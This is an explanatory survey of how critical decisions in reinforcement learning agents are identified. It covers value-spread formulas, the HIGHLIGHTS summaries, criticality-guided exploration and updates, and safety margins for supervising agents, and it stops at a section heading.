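# Identifying critical decisions in reinforcement learning agents' tasks

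## What makes one decision matter more than another?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. An agent that plays a video game or routes a truck makes thousands of decisions, sometimes millions, but only a few of them, called critical decisions, substantially change how the task turns out.

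The same action can matter more in one situation than in another. The usual example is the video game Pong, in which each player slides a paddle up and down to hit a ball back across the screen, and a player who misses loses the point. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods et al., 2024) points out that when the ball is far away, an agent that moves its paddle the wrong way has plenty of time to move it back. When the ball is almost at the paddle, the same mistake loses the point.

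Other games show the same pattern. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) observed that in the driving game Enduro, the choice between left and right matters only when a collision is near. *Apprentice* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recorded hand-written expert programs playing nine browser games and found that 93.2% of the steps were waiting steps, on which the program pressed and released nothing. Yet one mistimed key press could end the run. Some waiting steps also mattered, because those just before and after a key press were crucial for teaching an agent its timing.

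### States, actions and values

At each time step, the agent is in a state, which includes everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action, receives a reward (a number, often zero) and moves to a new state. An episode is one complete run of the task. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and the rule may involve chance.

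What the agent tries to maximize is the return, the total reward from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current action, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 10 if it comes immediately, 9 one step later, and 8.1 two steps later.

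The state value V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s if it follows a given policy. The action value Q(s,a) is its expected return if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. If the policy is optimal, V(s) is the largest Q(s,a) in that state. An action's value equals its expected immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times the expected value of the next state.

A critical state is one in which the choice of action makes a large difference to the return, and a critical decision is the choice the agent makes there. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car on a highway. With no other vehicles nearby, the car can speed up or slow down a little, or drift slightly to one side, with little effect on the outcome. But if the vehicle in front slams on its brakes, the car has to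 slow down immediately.

### The one-way-door task

A very small task makes these ideas exact. The agent starts in a corridor, where it can wait or go forward to a junction. At the junction, it can take the left exit, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, go right through a one-way door into a back room, or return to the corridor. The back room has two exits, each of which gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode. No other action gives a reward, nothing is random, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

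The values are easiest to find by working backward from the end. Both exits in the back room are worth 4, so the room is worth 4. Going right at the junction gives no immediate reward and leads to the back room one step later, so it is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The left exit is worth 10. Going back to the corridor cannot be worth more, because 10 is the largest reward anywhere and a detour only delays it. The junction is therefore worth 10, and going forward from the corridor is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting in the corridor and going back from the junction both put the agent in the corridor one step later, so each is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

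| State | Action | Value | Loss against the best action | Can the agent return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Forward | 9 | 0 | Yes |
| Corridor | Wait | 8.1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Junction | Left exit | 10 | 0 | No |
| Junction | Right, through the door | 3.6 | 6.4 | No |
| Junction | Back | 8.1 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Back room | Either exit | 4 | 0 | No |

### Stakes, reversibility and goals

People who call a decision important may mean that a lot depends on it, that they cannot undo it, or that it is the point where their different goals start to require different actions. These are different properties, and a decision in the task can have one without the others.

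The stakes in a state are the difference in return between its best action and the others. At the junction, a wrong choice can lower the return by 6.4 out of a possible 10. In the corridor it lowers it by 0.9, and in the back room it has no effect.

An action is reversible if some later sequence of actions returns the agent to the state it left. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) note in *There Is No Turning Back* that every action in a task without chance is either reversible or irreversible. When chance plays a part, reversibility is a matter of degree. The one-way-door task has four irreversible actions, which otherwise have little in common. Passing through the door is the worst mistake available, and leaving by the left exit is the best move in the task. The other two actions are the exits of the back room, and it makes no difference which one the agent takes.

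Grinsztajn and colleagues observe that irreversibility can be positive, when it permanently removes a risk, or negative, when it leads to regret. The puzzle game Sokoban has many cases of both. The player pushes boxes onto targets and can never pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) estimates that about half of all Sokoban levels require at least one irreversible action, for instance because a target lies next to a wall. An agent that refused every irreversible action would fail those levels. In the one-way-door task, it would move back and forth between the corridor and the junction forever and earn no reward.

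Stakes and reversibility are still connected. Suppose that a task has no penalties or randomness, and that taking an action and then undoing it takes n steps in all. After those n steps the agent can do whatever was best originally, so the action is worth at least γⁿ times the value of the state. In the table, going back from the junction creates a two-step detour, so its value is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same detour would lower the value by only 0.2, while the one-way door would still lower it by about 6. A quick way back therefore limits the loss, but a slow one may not. Ferret shows a Sokoban position in which undoing a single push takes 17 further actions. At γ = 0.9, an 18-step detour can lose 85% of a state's value, even though the push is reversible.

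In Pong, an agent that makes a wrong move while the ball is far away cannot return to the earlier state, because the ball has moved on, but it can still correct the mistake before the ball arrives. Being unable to return to a state is therefore different from being unable to recover from a mistake, and a method that detects one may miss the other.

A decision can depend on the goal only if the agent can have more than one goal. Suppose that the payoffs are swapped in half of the episodes, so that the left exit pays 4 and either exit of the back room pays 10, and that the agent learns at the start which version it faces. In the swapped version, going right at the junction is worth 9, going back 7.29 and leaving by the left exit 4, so the best action there changes from leaving left to going right. The agent needs to know its goal only at the junction, because in the corridor it should go forward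 in both versions, and in the back room the exits are still equal to each other.

In *InfoBot*, Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019) call a state where the right action depends on the goal a decision state. Their example is a T-shaped maze in which the agent starts at the foot and the goal may be at either end of the crossbar. The junction is the only decision state, because everywhere else the same habit works for both goals.

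A decision can have high stakes without depending on the goal. For example, a driver must brake for a stopped car ahead whatever the destination. A decision can also depend on the goal when little is at stake. If the back room's exits gave rewards of 4 and 4.1 and swapped places between episodes, the right exit would depend entirely on the goal, but choosing the wrong one would lose only a tenth of a point.

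### Importance is relative

The numbers in the table depend on the reward, the available actions and what the agent does afterwards, as well as on the state.

Changing a reward can change the stakes of a decision without changing how reversible it is. If one exit of the back room gave a reward of 0 instead of 4, the stakes in that room would rise from 0 to 4. The values at the junction would stay the same, because an agent that plays well would take the exit that still gives 4. The discount factor matters too. At γ = 0.4, the one-way door and the walk back to the corridor are each worth 1.6, so the agent loses as much from a short delay as from giving up the better exit permanently.

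The set of available actions matters just as much. Blocking the one-way door reduces the gap in value between the best and worst actions at the junction from 6.4 to 1.9. Adding a pit with a penalty of 100 to the corridor makes the corridor the most critical place in the task by this measure, even if no sensible agent would step into the pit.

*Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2022) defines criticality as how much the choice of action influences the expected return, and raises a similar puzzle about a car on an empty, straight road. Few people would call that situation critical, yet a sudden sharp turn would put the car into a wall. One remedy the paper suggests is to weight each action by the probability that the agent will take it, so that importance changes as the agent learns. In the paper's example, an open three-point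 shot matters less for a novice basketball player, who will probably miss, than for a professional. But under this weighting, the junction would be rated nearly unimportant for an agent that has learned never to use the one-way door, and someone deciding where to watch that agent might want it rated as important.

The policy that follows an action can even change how the alternatives rank. The table assumes perfect play after each action, but an agent might instead go forward in the corridor and always turn right at the junction. The junction is then worth 3.6 and the corridor 3.24, though a single departure to the left exit would still earn 10. Going back to the corridor is worth only 2.92, less than the one-way door, because the agent will turn right when it returns to the junction. Choosing back over left therefore loses 7.08, compared with 1.9 under perfect play. Waiting in the corridor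 loses only 0.32 instead of 0.9, because there is less reward to delay.

An action value also describes a single departure from the policy, after which the agent follows the policy again, but real mistakes often happen several in a row. In the original task, one wait in the corridor reduces the total reward by 0.9, while five consecutive waits reduce it by 3.7. Grushin and colleagues therefore measure the loss after several consecutive random actions. They express it in the task's units of reward so that a user can judge whether it is large.

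### Why people look for critical decisions

Identifying critical decisions helps with debugging. When an agent loses a game or delivers a shipment 20 hours late, an analyst has a long record of actions to review and would rather start with the few that had the greatest effect. It also helps with supervision. Grushin and colleagues describe a team in charge of several drones or self-driving trucks, which could turn its attention to whichever vehicle is at a point where a wrong action would have serious consequences. Supervision is harder than debugging because the warning has to come before the mistake and the computation has to be quick.

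Focusing on critical decisions can also speed up learning. Ordinary one-step methods carry information about a reward back through the preceding states one at a time, which is slow when a long stretch of states offers nothing to decide. Spielberg and Azaria's algorithm lets a state learn directly from the next critical one. They tested it on a small branching-road task, marking the junctions and end points as critical by hand. It found the best route after about 1,000 episodes, compared with about 6,000 for the standard method, Q-learning. More recent work applies the idea to agents built on language models. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained web-search agents only on actions from states they estimated to be critical, and got more accurate answers than the usual method while updating on 72% fewer actions. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise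 restricts training to steps whose effect on the outcome has been verified.

The remaining reason to identify critical decisions is to explain an agent's behavior to people, who can't inspect what it would do in every state but can look at a few. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm selects the states from simulated play in which a wrong action would most reduce future reward, along with the moments around them. *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses it as a baseline in a user study. Huang and colleagues wanted to help people decide whether to use a robot at all and when to take over from it.

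In the doctoral thesis *On Actions that Matter*, Ferret (2022) concedes that the importance of an action is somewhat vague, because actions serve different purposes. An action may matter for the score, for reaching a particular place, or for what the agent can learn from it. This vagueness seems unavoidable unless one specifies what the measure of importance is for.

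## How is a decision's importance read from the agent's value estimates?

An agent trained by Q-learning or a similar method estimates Q(s,a) for every available action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. These estimates can also be used to find the agent's critical decisions, by measuring how far apart they are in a given state. Researchers have devised several formulas for this value spread. The formulas give high scores to different patterns of values, so they sometimes rank the same states differently.

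### Formulas for value spread

The oldest formula subtracts the lowest action value from the highest:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, used the spread in value estimates to decide when a trained agent should advise a beginner. They credit the measure to Clouse's doctoral thesis, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996), which used it to approximate a learner's confidence. Clouse's learner asked for help when the spread in its own estimates was low, whereas Torrey and Taylor's teacher offered help when the spread in the teacher's estimates was high. A small spread in a beginner's estimates may only mean that it has not learned much yet, while a small spread in an expert's estimates suggests that the choice is unimportant.

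Subtracting the worst action's value from the best action's gives a high score to any state with at least one disastrous action. Subtracting the second-best value instead gives a high score only if one action is clearly better than the rest. Amitai and Amir (2022) used this second measure in *I Don't Think So* and credit it to Huber and colleagues (2020). Huang and colleagues subtracted the average action value from the best one, which measures how much value an agent would lose on average by choosing its next action at random.

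Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, used the variance of Q over the actions, with every action weighted equally. They derived it from a definition of importance as the uncertainty about the return that choosing an action removes:

importance(s) = Var(return | s) − E[Var(return | s,a)] = Var[Q(s,a)]

Before the agent acts, its return is uncertain partly because it could take different actions and partly because of chance and later decisions. Fixing the action removes only the first part, which equals the variance of the action values. This variance measures the state's importance. Because variance squares differences, doubling every gap between the values makes a state four times as important.

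The table gives the results of the four formulas for the one-way-door task and two altered versions of it. In one version, the 100-point pit is in the corridor, and falling in ends the episode. The other lists the junction's left exit twice, so two actions have the same effect.

| Measure | Corridor | Junction | Back room | Corridor with pit | Junction with left exit listed twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
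| Best minus worst | 0.9 | 6.4 | 0 | 109 | 6.4 |
| Best minus second-best | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Best minus average | 0.45 | 2.77 | 0 | 36.6 | 2.08 |
| Variance | 0.20 | 7.20 | 0 | 2,619 | 6.84 |

In the original task, all four measures rank the junction first and the back room last, but they differ in how far apart they place the states. The junction is about 36 times as important as the corridor by variance, but only about twice as important by best minus second-best, because going back to the corridor is a fairly minor mistake.

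With the pit added, three of the measures give the corridor a far higher score than the junction, and only best minus second-best is unaffected by the pit. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, acknowledge that best minus worst may make little sense when there are many possible actions, because an agent will never consider the worst of them. Spielberg and Azaria suggest weighting each action by how likely the agent is to take it, which would also reduce the pit's influence.

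Best minus second-best falls to zero when two actions lead to the left exit, although the agent's real options are the same as before. Duplicate actions also change best minus average. A second action leading to the left exit lowers it from 2.77 to 2.08, and a second action leading to the one-way door raises it to 3.68. Duplicates occur in ordinary games such as Pong, where moving a paddle toward a wall it already touches has the same effect as doing nothing.

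A large gap in a single state can also close quickly. Amitai and Amir compared pairs of agents and described a case in which each agent rates the other's action as poor, yet both reach the same position a few steps later, for example after one overtakes a car on the left and the other on the right. They therefore let both agents play on for several steps and compared the values of the states the agents reached.

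### Reading importance from the policy

If an agent chooses its actions with certain probabilities, those probabilities can also indicate which states matter. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices:

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action in s, and highest if it takes every action equally often. Under Huang and colleagues' policy-based definition, a state is critical if the policy's entropy there is below a chosen threshold.

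Policy entropy does not reliably show a decision's importance for an ordinary agent, which gains nothing by varying its actions when one is even slightly better. In the one-way-door task, the best policy always goes forward in the corridor and always goes left at the junction, so its entropy is zero in both states, although a mistake can be far worse at the junction. In the back room, the agent may always take the same exit without that exit being better, so its entropy can be zero there too.

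Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning avoids this by rewarding randomness. At every step, the agent receives its usual reward plus a bonus of α times the entropy of its policy in that state, so it varies its actions wherever doing so loses little reward. With α = 1 and natural logarithms, the best policy at the junction takes the left exit 78% of the time, goes back 22% of the time and uses the one-way door about once in 400 visits. In the corridor it goes forward 62% of the time, and in the back room it takes each exit half the time. The entropies are 0.54 at the junction, 0.66 in the corridor and 0.69 in the back room, which correctly ranks the junction as the most critical and the back room as the least. But with α = 0.1, the agent goes forward in the corridor more than 99.9% of the time, and the corridor again looks as critical as the junction.

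Huang and colleagues trained their agents with soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy method that learns both a policy and action values, so they could try both definitions. They found the action values more reliable, because a policy can exploit quirks of its environment to raise its entropy. For example, some environments clip actions, replacing any action beyond a limit with the limit itself. An agent steering fully left can then spread its choices over many settings beyond the limit and collect the bonus for randomness, even though every setting has the same effect.

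### The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm

Amir and Amir used best minus worst to select short clips of an agent's behavior for people to watch. In their experiments, the algorithm ran a Pac-Man agent through 50 simulated games and kept five clips of 40 steps each. It makes its selection during play, so it never has to store a whole game:

1. After each action, the algorithm adds the state and the action to a running record of the last 40 steps, and computes the state's importance from the agent's own action values.
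2. If the summary has fewer than five clips, the state earns a place in it. If the summary is full, the state earns a place only by being more important than the least important state already there, which it replaces.
3. Ten steps later, the algorithm saves the running record as the clip. A viewer therefore sees the 29 steps before the important state, the state itself and the ten steps after it.
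4. For 50 steps after selecting a state, the algorithm considers no others, which keeps the clips from overlapping.

Because of the waiting period, if a fairly important state comes shortly before a more important one, the algorithm selects the earlier state and skips the later one. Running many games makes this less of a problem, since a state similar to the skipped one will probably come up again.

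The summary can also fill up with near-copies of one situation. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV changes the comparison in step 2. It finds the state in the summary most similar to the new one, for instance by the distance between lists of numbers that describe them. The new state can replace only that state, and only if it is more important. Suppose a summary contains a narrow escape from a ghost with importance 400 and a power pellet with importance 150, and the agent then makes another narrow escape with importance 300. The original algorithm would drop the pellet and show two escapes. The variant compares the new escape with the old one and keeps the pellet because the new escape is less important than the old one.

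People who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries were better at picking the stronger of two agents than people who saw random clips. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) still uses HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as the baseline for summaries written by a language model. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists policy summaries, including sets of critical states, as one of four main ways to explain an agent's whole policy.

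### Using importance during learning

Torrey and Taylor tested whether advice helps more when a teacher saves it for important states. In Pac-Man, the teacher could suggest an action only 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. In one comparison, giving all the advice at the start produced no statistically significant speedup over giving none, while giving it in states with a high best-minus-worst score did speed up learning. The advantage was usually small, however, and it disappeared in some pairings of teacher and student. Torrey and Taylor also tried ten importance thresholds for each pairing and reported the best, which favors the method somewhat. The best-minus-worst score measures how much the choice of action matters in a state, but the student may already know what to do there. Advice worked even better when the teacher gave it only in important states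 where the student was about to make a mistake.

Karino and colleagues used importance to decide when an agent should explore. While learning, an agent has to both exploit, by taking the action with the highest estimate, and explore, by trying other actions. The common ε-greedy method explores with the same probability, ε, in every state. This works poorly if the route to the goal includes a narrow path between cliffs, because a random step off the path ends the attempt, and the agent rarely gets to explore what lies beyond.

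One agent calculates the variance of its action values in each state and treats the 10% of states with the highest variance as critical. In those states it exploits 95% of the time and explores the other 5% because its estimates may still be wrong. Elsewhere it explores more than the ordinary agent does, so that the two agents exploit about equally often overall. Any difference in learning should then come from where the agent explores.

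The first test used a maze of 121 cells with a column of cliffs down the middle and a single gap. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and falling off a cliff gave a reward of -1 and ended the episode. After training, the gap had the highest variance in the maze. Over 100 runs of each method, the median number of steps to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 to 6,450.

The method also helped in two harder tasks, with 25 runs per method. In the video game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a moving plate, the agent scored higher than an ε-greedy agent for the last 97.5% of two million training steps. Its critical states were those in which it had to move the plate toward the ball. Once the plate was certain to meet the ball, the variance was low, and the agent could experiment with where to hit it. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the benefit appeared only after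 about 720,000 of two million steps. The benefit remained in a comparison with a control agent that exploited just as often but at random moments, which suggests that the variance identified useful states.

In some Walker2d runs, performance rose sharply soon after the agent's ten most critical states began to resemble its final ten at the end of training. Karino and colleagues suggest that a few states carry information that speeds up learning. But better value estimates would improve both the agent's performance and its list of critical states, so the timing alone doesn't show that finding those states caused the improvement.

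Spielberg and Azaria used criticality to decide how far ahead an agent should look when it updates an estimate. A one-step update combines the next reward with the estimated value of the next state. An n-step update adds up n rewards before using an estimate. It is faster, but it includes the results of later choices, which may have been poor.

Their algorithm gives every state a criticality between 0 and 1. To set the length of an update, it adds up the criticalities of the states that follow until the total reaches 1. If the next three states have criticalities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, it makes a three-step update. A long stretch of unimportant states therefore produces a long update, and a critical state ends it at once. Several moderately important decisions in a row can also end an update, which would not happen if the algorithm waited for one state above a threshold.

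The criticality-based agent learned faster than an agent using very long updates in a branching-road task where the best destination is hidden among many bad ones. The Monte Carlo method, which updates from the rest of the episode, lowers its estimate of the first turn whenever the last turn goes badly, and it needed more than 500 episodes to find the best route. The criticality-based agent stopped its updates at the intermediate junction and needed about 30. In a shooting game with a single bullet, every state before the shot had a criticality of 1 and every state after it had 0. The criticality-based agent reached an average score of zero in this game after about 100 episodes, compared with 1,500 for Q-learning.

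In those tasks, a person had supplied the criticality. In Pong, Spielberg and Azaria compared a hand-written rule with an estimate the agent learned. The rule raised the criticality steadily as the ball approached and set it to zero when the ball moved away. With it, the agent matched the game's built-in opponent after about 3,500 games, roughly twice as fast as a standard deep-learning agent. The learned version, which divided the variance of the action values by the largest variance seen so far, did less well than the rule and only slightly better than Monte Carlo. It correctly gave lower criticality to states in which the ball was moving away, but the contrast was weaker than in the hand-written rule. Dividing by the maximum may be part of the problem, since a single extreme variance lowers the criticality of every other state and makes the updates longer, more like those of Monte Carlo.

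### How the estimates change during training

An agent's value estimates can also stop showing that a state is critical while the agent continues to perform well. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a version of the cliff maze with continuous positions and measured the variance of their action values every 100 episodes. Five agents reduced their exploration on a fixed schedule, and another five reduced it only when their average reward exceeded its previous best.

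Both groups stopped improving after about 1,200 episodes and earned similar rewards. They passed through the gap about equally often, around 6,000 times each. But in maps of the variance, the gap faded for an agent on the fixed schedule and was still visible at the end for an agent on the adaptive schedule. The researchers call this fading "unlearning" and attribute it to the actions the agents tried in the gap. Agents on the adaptive schedule mostly moved left and right, which kept them alive and let them explore for longer, while those on the fixed schedule also moved up and down, into the cliffs.

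This explanation is puzzling because the agents that lost the information had more experience of falling. They may have forgotten, though the study didn't test this. The agents learned from a memory of limited size, and as they stopped falling, new experiences would have replaced the old falls. The maps are also normalized, so growing variance elsewhere can make the gap fade.

The same researchers then trained agents to drive on a simulated highway and measured the variance in four dangerous scenes built by hand. With the fixed schedule, the variance rose for about 1,000 episodes and then fell in all four scenes, even as the agents' rewards kept improving. With the adaptive schedule, it kept rising in three scenes but fell in the fourth after about 1,500 episodes. An agent that scores well may therefore have values that no longer identify the dangerous states. High variance is not conclusive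 either, since Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues note that it may reflect uncertainty in the estimates rather than real differences between the actions.

### Where the estimates go wrong

An agent only has to pick the best action to play well, but measuring value spread also requires good estimates for the actions it avoids. The agent tries those actions less often as its play improves.

In the one-way-door task, suppose an agent has found the left exit but has never opened the door, and its estimate for the door happens to be 9. It will still play perfectly, but the spread between its best and worst estimates at the junction will be 1.9 instead of 6.4. Suppose another agent has never tried the left exit, so its estimate for that exit is still the initial 0. It values the door at 3.6 and going back at 2.9, so its spread is 3.6. This agent correctly marks the junction as the most critical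 state, but it ranks the left exit, the best action there, last.

Errors in the value estimates can also cause false alarms by making a harmless choice look dangerous. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes a game-playing agent whose action values reflected a "paranoia" about being penalized for attacking its own units, which the paper treats as a kind of bug in the estimates.

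Value estimates from different agents are also hard to compare, as *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. Amitai and Amir rescaled each agent's values to a common range of 0 to 1 before comparing them, but this does not correct any errors in them.

Amir and Amir expected weak agents to miss states that people would consider important, and suggested combining the importance estimates of several agents. That would help if the agents make different mistakes, but if none of them has tried a particular action, they may all rank it last.

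## How is importance tested by changing what the agent does?

An agent's value estimates may be wrong, and they are least reliable for the actions it avoids. Researchers can test a decision's importance more directly by making the agent do something else and measuring how much reward it loses. This usually takes a simulator and a lot of computing, so they have also developed less demanding methods, some of which need only recordings of past episodes.

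### True criticality

Grushin and colleagues replace the agent's next n actions with random ones and then let it follow its policy again. The average loss is the true criticality of the moment t at which the random actions begin:

c(t,n) = E[return if the agent follows its policy] − E[return if its first n actions from t are random]

Each random action is equally likely to be any of the available ones, including the one the agent would have chosen anyway.

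With n = 1, this measure matches one of the formulas for value spread. If the agent plays perfectly and its values are exact, true criticality equals best minus average, which is 2.77 at the junction of the one-way-door task. Longer runs of random actions add something that the formulas leave out:

| State | 1 random action | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.45 | 1.90 | 2.61 | 3.13 |
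| Junction | 2.77 | 2.90 | 3.34 | 3.55 |
| Back room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the corridor, a second random action quadruples the expected loss, because the agent may walk to the junction and then through the one-way door. At the junction, a second random action adds little to the expected loss, because two of the three possible first actions already determine the reward.

An exact calculation would have to cover every possible sequence of actions. In Pong, with six actions, there are about 2.8 trillion sequences of length 16. Grushin and colleagues therefore estimate the average from a sample:

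1. Run the agent up to time t and save the state of the game.
2. Let the agent continue with its own policy for h steps and record the discounted reward.
3. Go back to the saved state, take n random actions, let the agent play the rest of the h steps and record the discounted reward again.
4. Repeat step 3 with new random actions until the average is precise enough, then subtract it from the result of step 2.

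Each estimate used at least ten trials, and the trials stopped once there was 95% confidence that the average was within 0.2 of the true value. With a discount factor of 0.99, h was set to 459 steps, because a reward further away than that counts for less than 1% of its value.

The procedure assumes that the task is deterministic, so that the same actions always lead to the same states, and that the program can save a state and return to it. If chance plays a part, step 2 needs many runs as well. If the task is deterministic but the program can't restore a state, it can restart the episode and repeat the same actions up to time t, which takes longer. The method does not work when the task involves chance and the program can't restore a state, as is the case for most tasks outside a simulator.

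Grushin and colleagues decided against replacing each action with the one the agent rates worst, because the agent may be wrong about which action that is, and the test would then miss real dangers. They also rejected measuring importance by the variance in reward across actions, using an example with 21 actions. In one state, the agent's choice earns 100 and every other action earns −100, so a random action loses about 190 on average, and the variance is about 1,814. In another state, the rewards are evenly spaced from −100 to 100, so a random action loses only 100 on average, but the variance is about 3,667. Variance would therefore rank the second state as more important, even though a random action loses less there.

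True criticality has its own weakness because it takes the agent's policy as the standard. For example, the agent that always turns right at the junction earns 3.6 from there, while a random action followed by the same policy earns 5.5 on average, so the true criticality is −1.9. By this measure, the junction matters less than the back room, where the choice makes no difference, even though the agent makes a serious mistake at the junction every time. Comparing the random actions with an optimal policy would solve the problem, but nobody has an optimal policy for a hard task.

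### Safety margins

Simulating hundreds of futures is too slow for a warning system. An agent can compute its value spread almost instantly, but a supervisor cannot tell from a spread of 5 how much is at risk. Grushin and colleagues combined the two approaches. They define a proxy criticality as a quantity that is quick to compute and tends to rise with true criticality, and they used simulations to work out how much lost reward each proxy value corresponds to.

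Their agents were trained with two methods, APE-X and A3C. APE-X produces action values, so the proxy was the highest action value minus the lowest. A3C produces action probabilities, so the proxy was the highest log probability minus the lowest.

The result is a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can take before the expected loss exceeds a limit the user chooses. With a limit of 2 in the one-way-door task, the corridor has a safety margin of two actions, because the expected loss is 1.90 after two random actions and 2.61 after three. The margin is zero at the junction and unlimited in the back room.

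To estimate safety margins from the proxy, Grushin and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes for each agent and picked one moment from each. They chose half of the moments at random and the other half to cover the whole range of proxy values, because high values are rare. At each moment, they estimated the true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. Then, for each proxy value, they found the loss that 95% of similar moments stay below. An agent can look up its safety margin in the resulting table as it acts. Collecting the data for two games and two agents took about a week on one desktop computer. On moments held back for testing, the 95% bound held at least 93% of the time in every setting.

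One of the games was Beamrider, in which the player pilots a ship and shoots at enemies. For the A3C agent, a single random action had little effect on reward unless the proxy was above 5, but 16 in a row usually reduced reward even when the proxy was as low as 1. With the limit on lost reward set at one unit, this agent's safety margin averaged 9.2 actions over whole games and 2.5 on the step before its ship was destroyed.

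Just before 47% of the A3C agent's losses, the proxy was among the highest 5% of its values, so the safety margin was among its lowest 5%. For the APE-X agent, the figure was only 22%. Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent about half of an agent's errors. That seems optimistic, since a warning one step before the ship explodes leaves a person almost no time to react, and the researchers did not test whether a different action at that point would have saved the ship. Earlier warnings were weaker. With a limit of half a unit of reward, the APE-X agent's safety margin four steps before death was no lower than its average.

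In Pong, the A3C agent played almost perfectly, winning by an average of more than 20 points out of a possible 21. Its proxy was still too low in some important situations, those where it took values between 4 and 8. So even when an agent plays very well, its proxy can be a poor guide to when its actions matter. To guard against this, Grushin and colleagues adjusted the table so that a higher proxy value never gives a larger safety margin. This adjustment can only make the margins more cautious, so a poor proxy makes some safe moments look dangerous.

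In Pong, random actions could leave the APE-X agent "confused" after they stopped, so that it lost a second point while following its own policy. In some cases this happened more often after 16 random actions than after 32. A safety margin of 32 would be misleading if 16 already caused too large a loss, so the definition requires the loss to stay within the limit for every smaller number of random actions as well.

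Comparing the proxy with true criticality also exposes errors that other tests overlook. Researchers usually check a measure of importance by disrupting the agent at the highest-scoring moments and seeing whether its reward falls. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* that this test can miss a dangerous moment with a low score, because nobody disrupts the agent there.

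### Replacing decisions with a default action

Replacing an agent's actions with random ones is a harsh test in some tasks. A car on a straight road does well if it keeps steering as it was, but not if it steers at random. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) looked for the states in which the agent's own choice does better than a simple default action, such as repeating its previous action.

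They borrowed a technique called fault localization from software testing. To find a bug, it compares which lines of a program run in failed tests and which run in successful ones. Pouget and colleagues applied it to states instead of lines:

1. Choose a condition for success, such as earning more than a certain reward. The method works best if runs succeed and fail about equally often.
2. Run the agent. The first time it reaches a state, decide at random whether it will take the default action there for the rest of the run.
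3. Record whether the run succeeds. Over many runs, count the successes and failures for each state, separately for runs in which the agent made its own choice there and runs in which it took the default.
4. Rank the states by how strongly success depends on the agent making its own choice.

Suppose runs succeed 90% of the time when the agent makes its own choice in a certain state and 25% of the time when it takes the default. That state ranks above one where the two rates are 60% and 55%.

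The ranking depends on the default action. In the one-way-door task, the junction would look unimportant if the default there were the left exit, because the agent could not improve on it. But in most of the Atari games that Pouget and colleagues tried, switching the default from repeating the last action to taking a random one changed the results by no more than 10%.

A ranking of states can be tested with a pruned policy, which follows the original agent in the top-ranked states and takes a default action everywhere else. The smallest share of states in which the pruned policy had to follow the agent to recover 90% of the original reward was 21% in Pong and 10% in Breakout. With the states in random order, it was 79% in Pong and 100% in Breakout.

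A small share of states can still account for most of an agent's decisions, because some states come up far more often than others:

| Task | States in which the agent's own choice was needed | Steps on which the agent made its own choice |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 31% | 22% |
| Pong | 21% | 42% |
| Breakout | 10% | 54% |
| MiniGrid (finding a way through a wall) | 49% | 76% |
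| Demon Attack | 20% | 98% |

Pouget and colleagues conjectured that only a small subset of an agent's decisions improves on the default. Their results support this in some tasks but not in most. In four of the 23 Atari games they tested, the pruned agent recovered 90% of the reward while making its own choice on fewer than 60% of steps. In another 13, it needed to choose for itself on at least 84% of steps, and in the remaining six it never recovered 90% of the reward.

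Some of these failures are due to the method. An Atari game has so many screens that the test runs never reach most of them, and the pruned agent takes the default action in any state that has no rank. Pouget and colleagues shrank each screen to a grey image of 18 by 14 pixels so that similar screens would count as one state. In Breakout, they also tried describing the screen by the positions of the ball and the paddle. The pruned agent then needed its own choices on 41% of steps, down from 54%. The number of decisions that appear important therefore depends partly on how the researcher groups the states.

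They also compared a strong CartPole agent with a weak one. The two chose the same action in 80% of the states ranked in the top tenth by importance. This suggests that agents learn the most important decisions first and differ in skill mostly on the lower-ranked ones.

### Learning a mask

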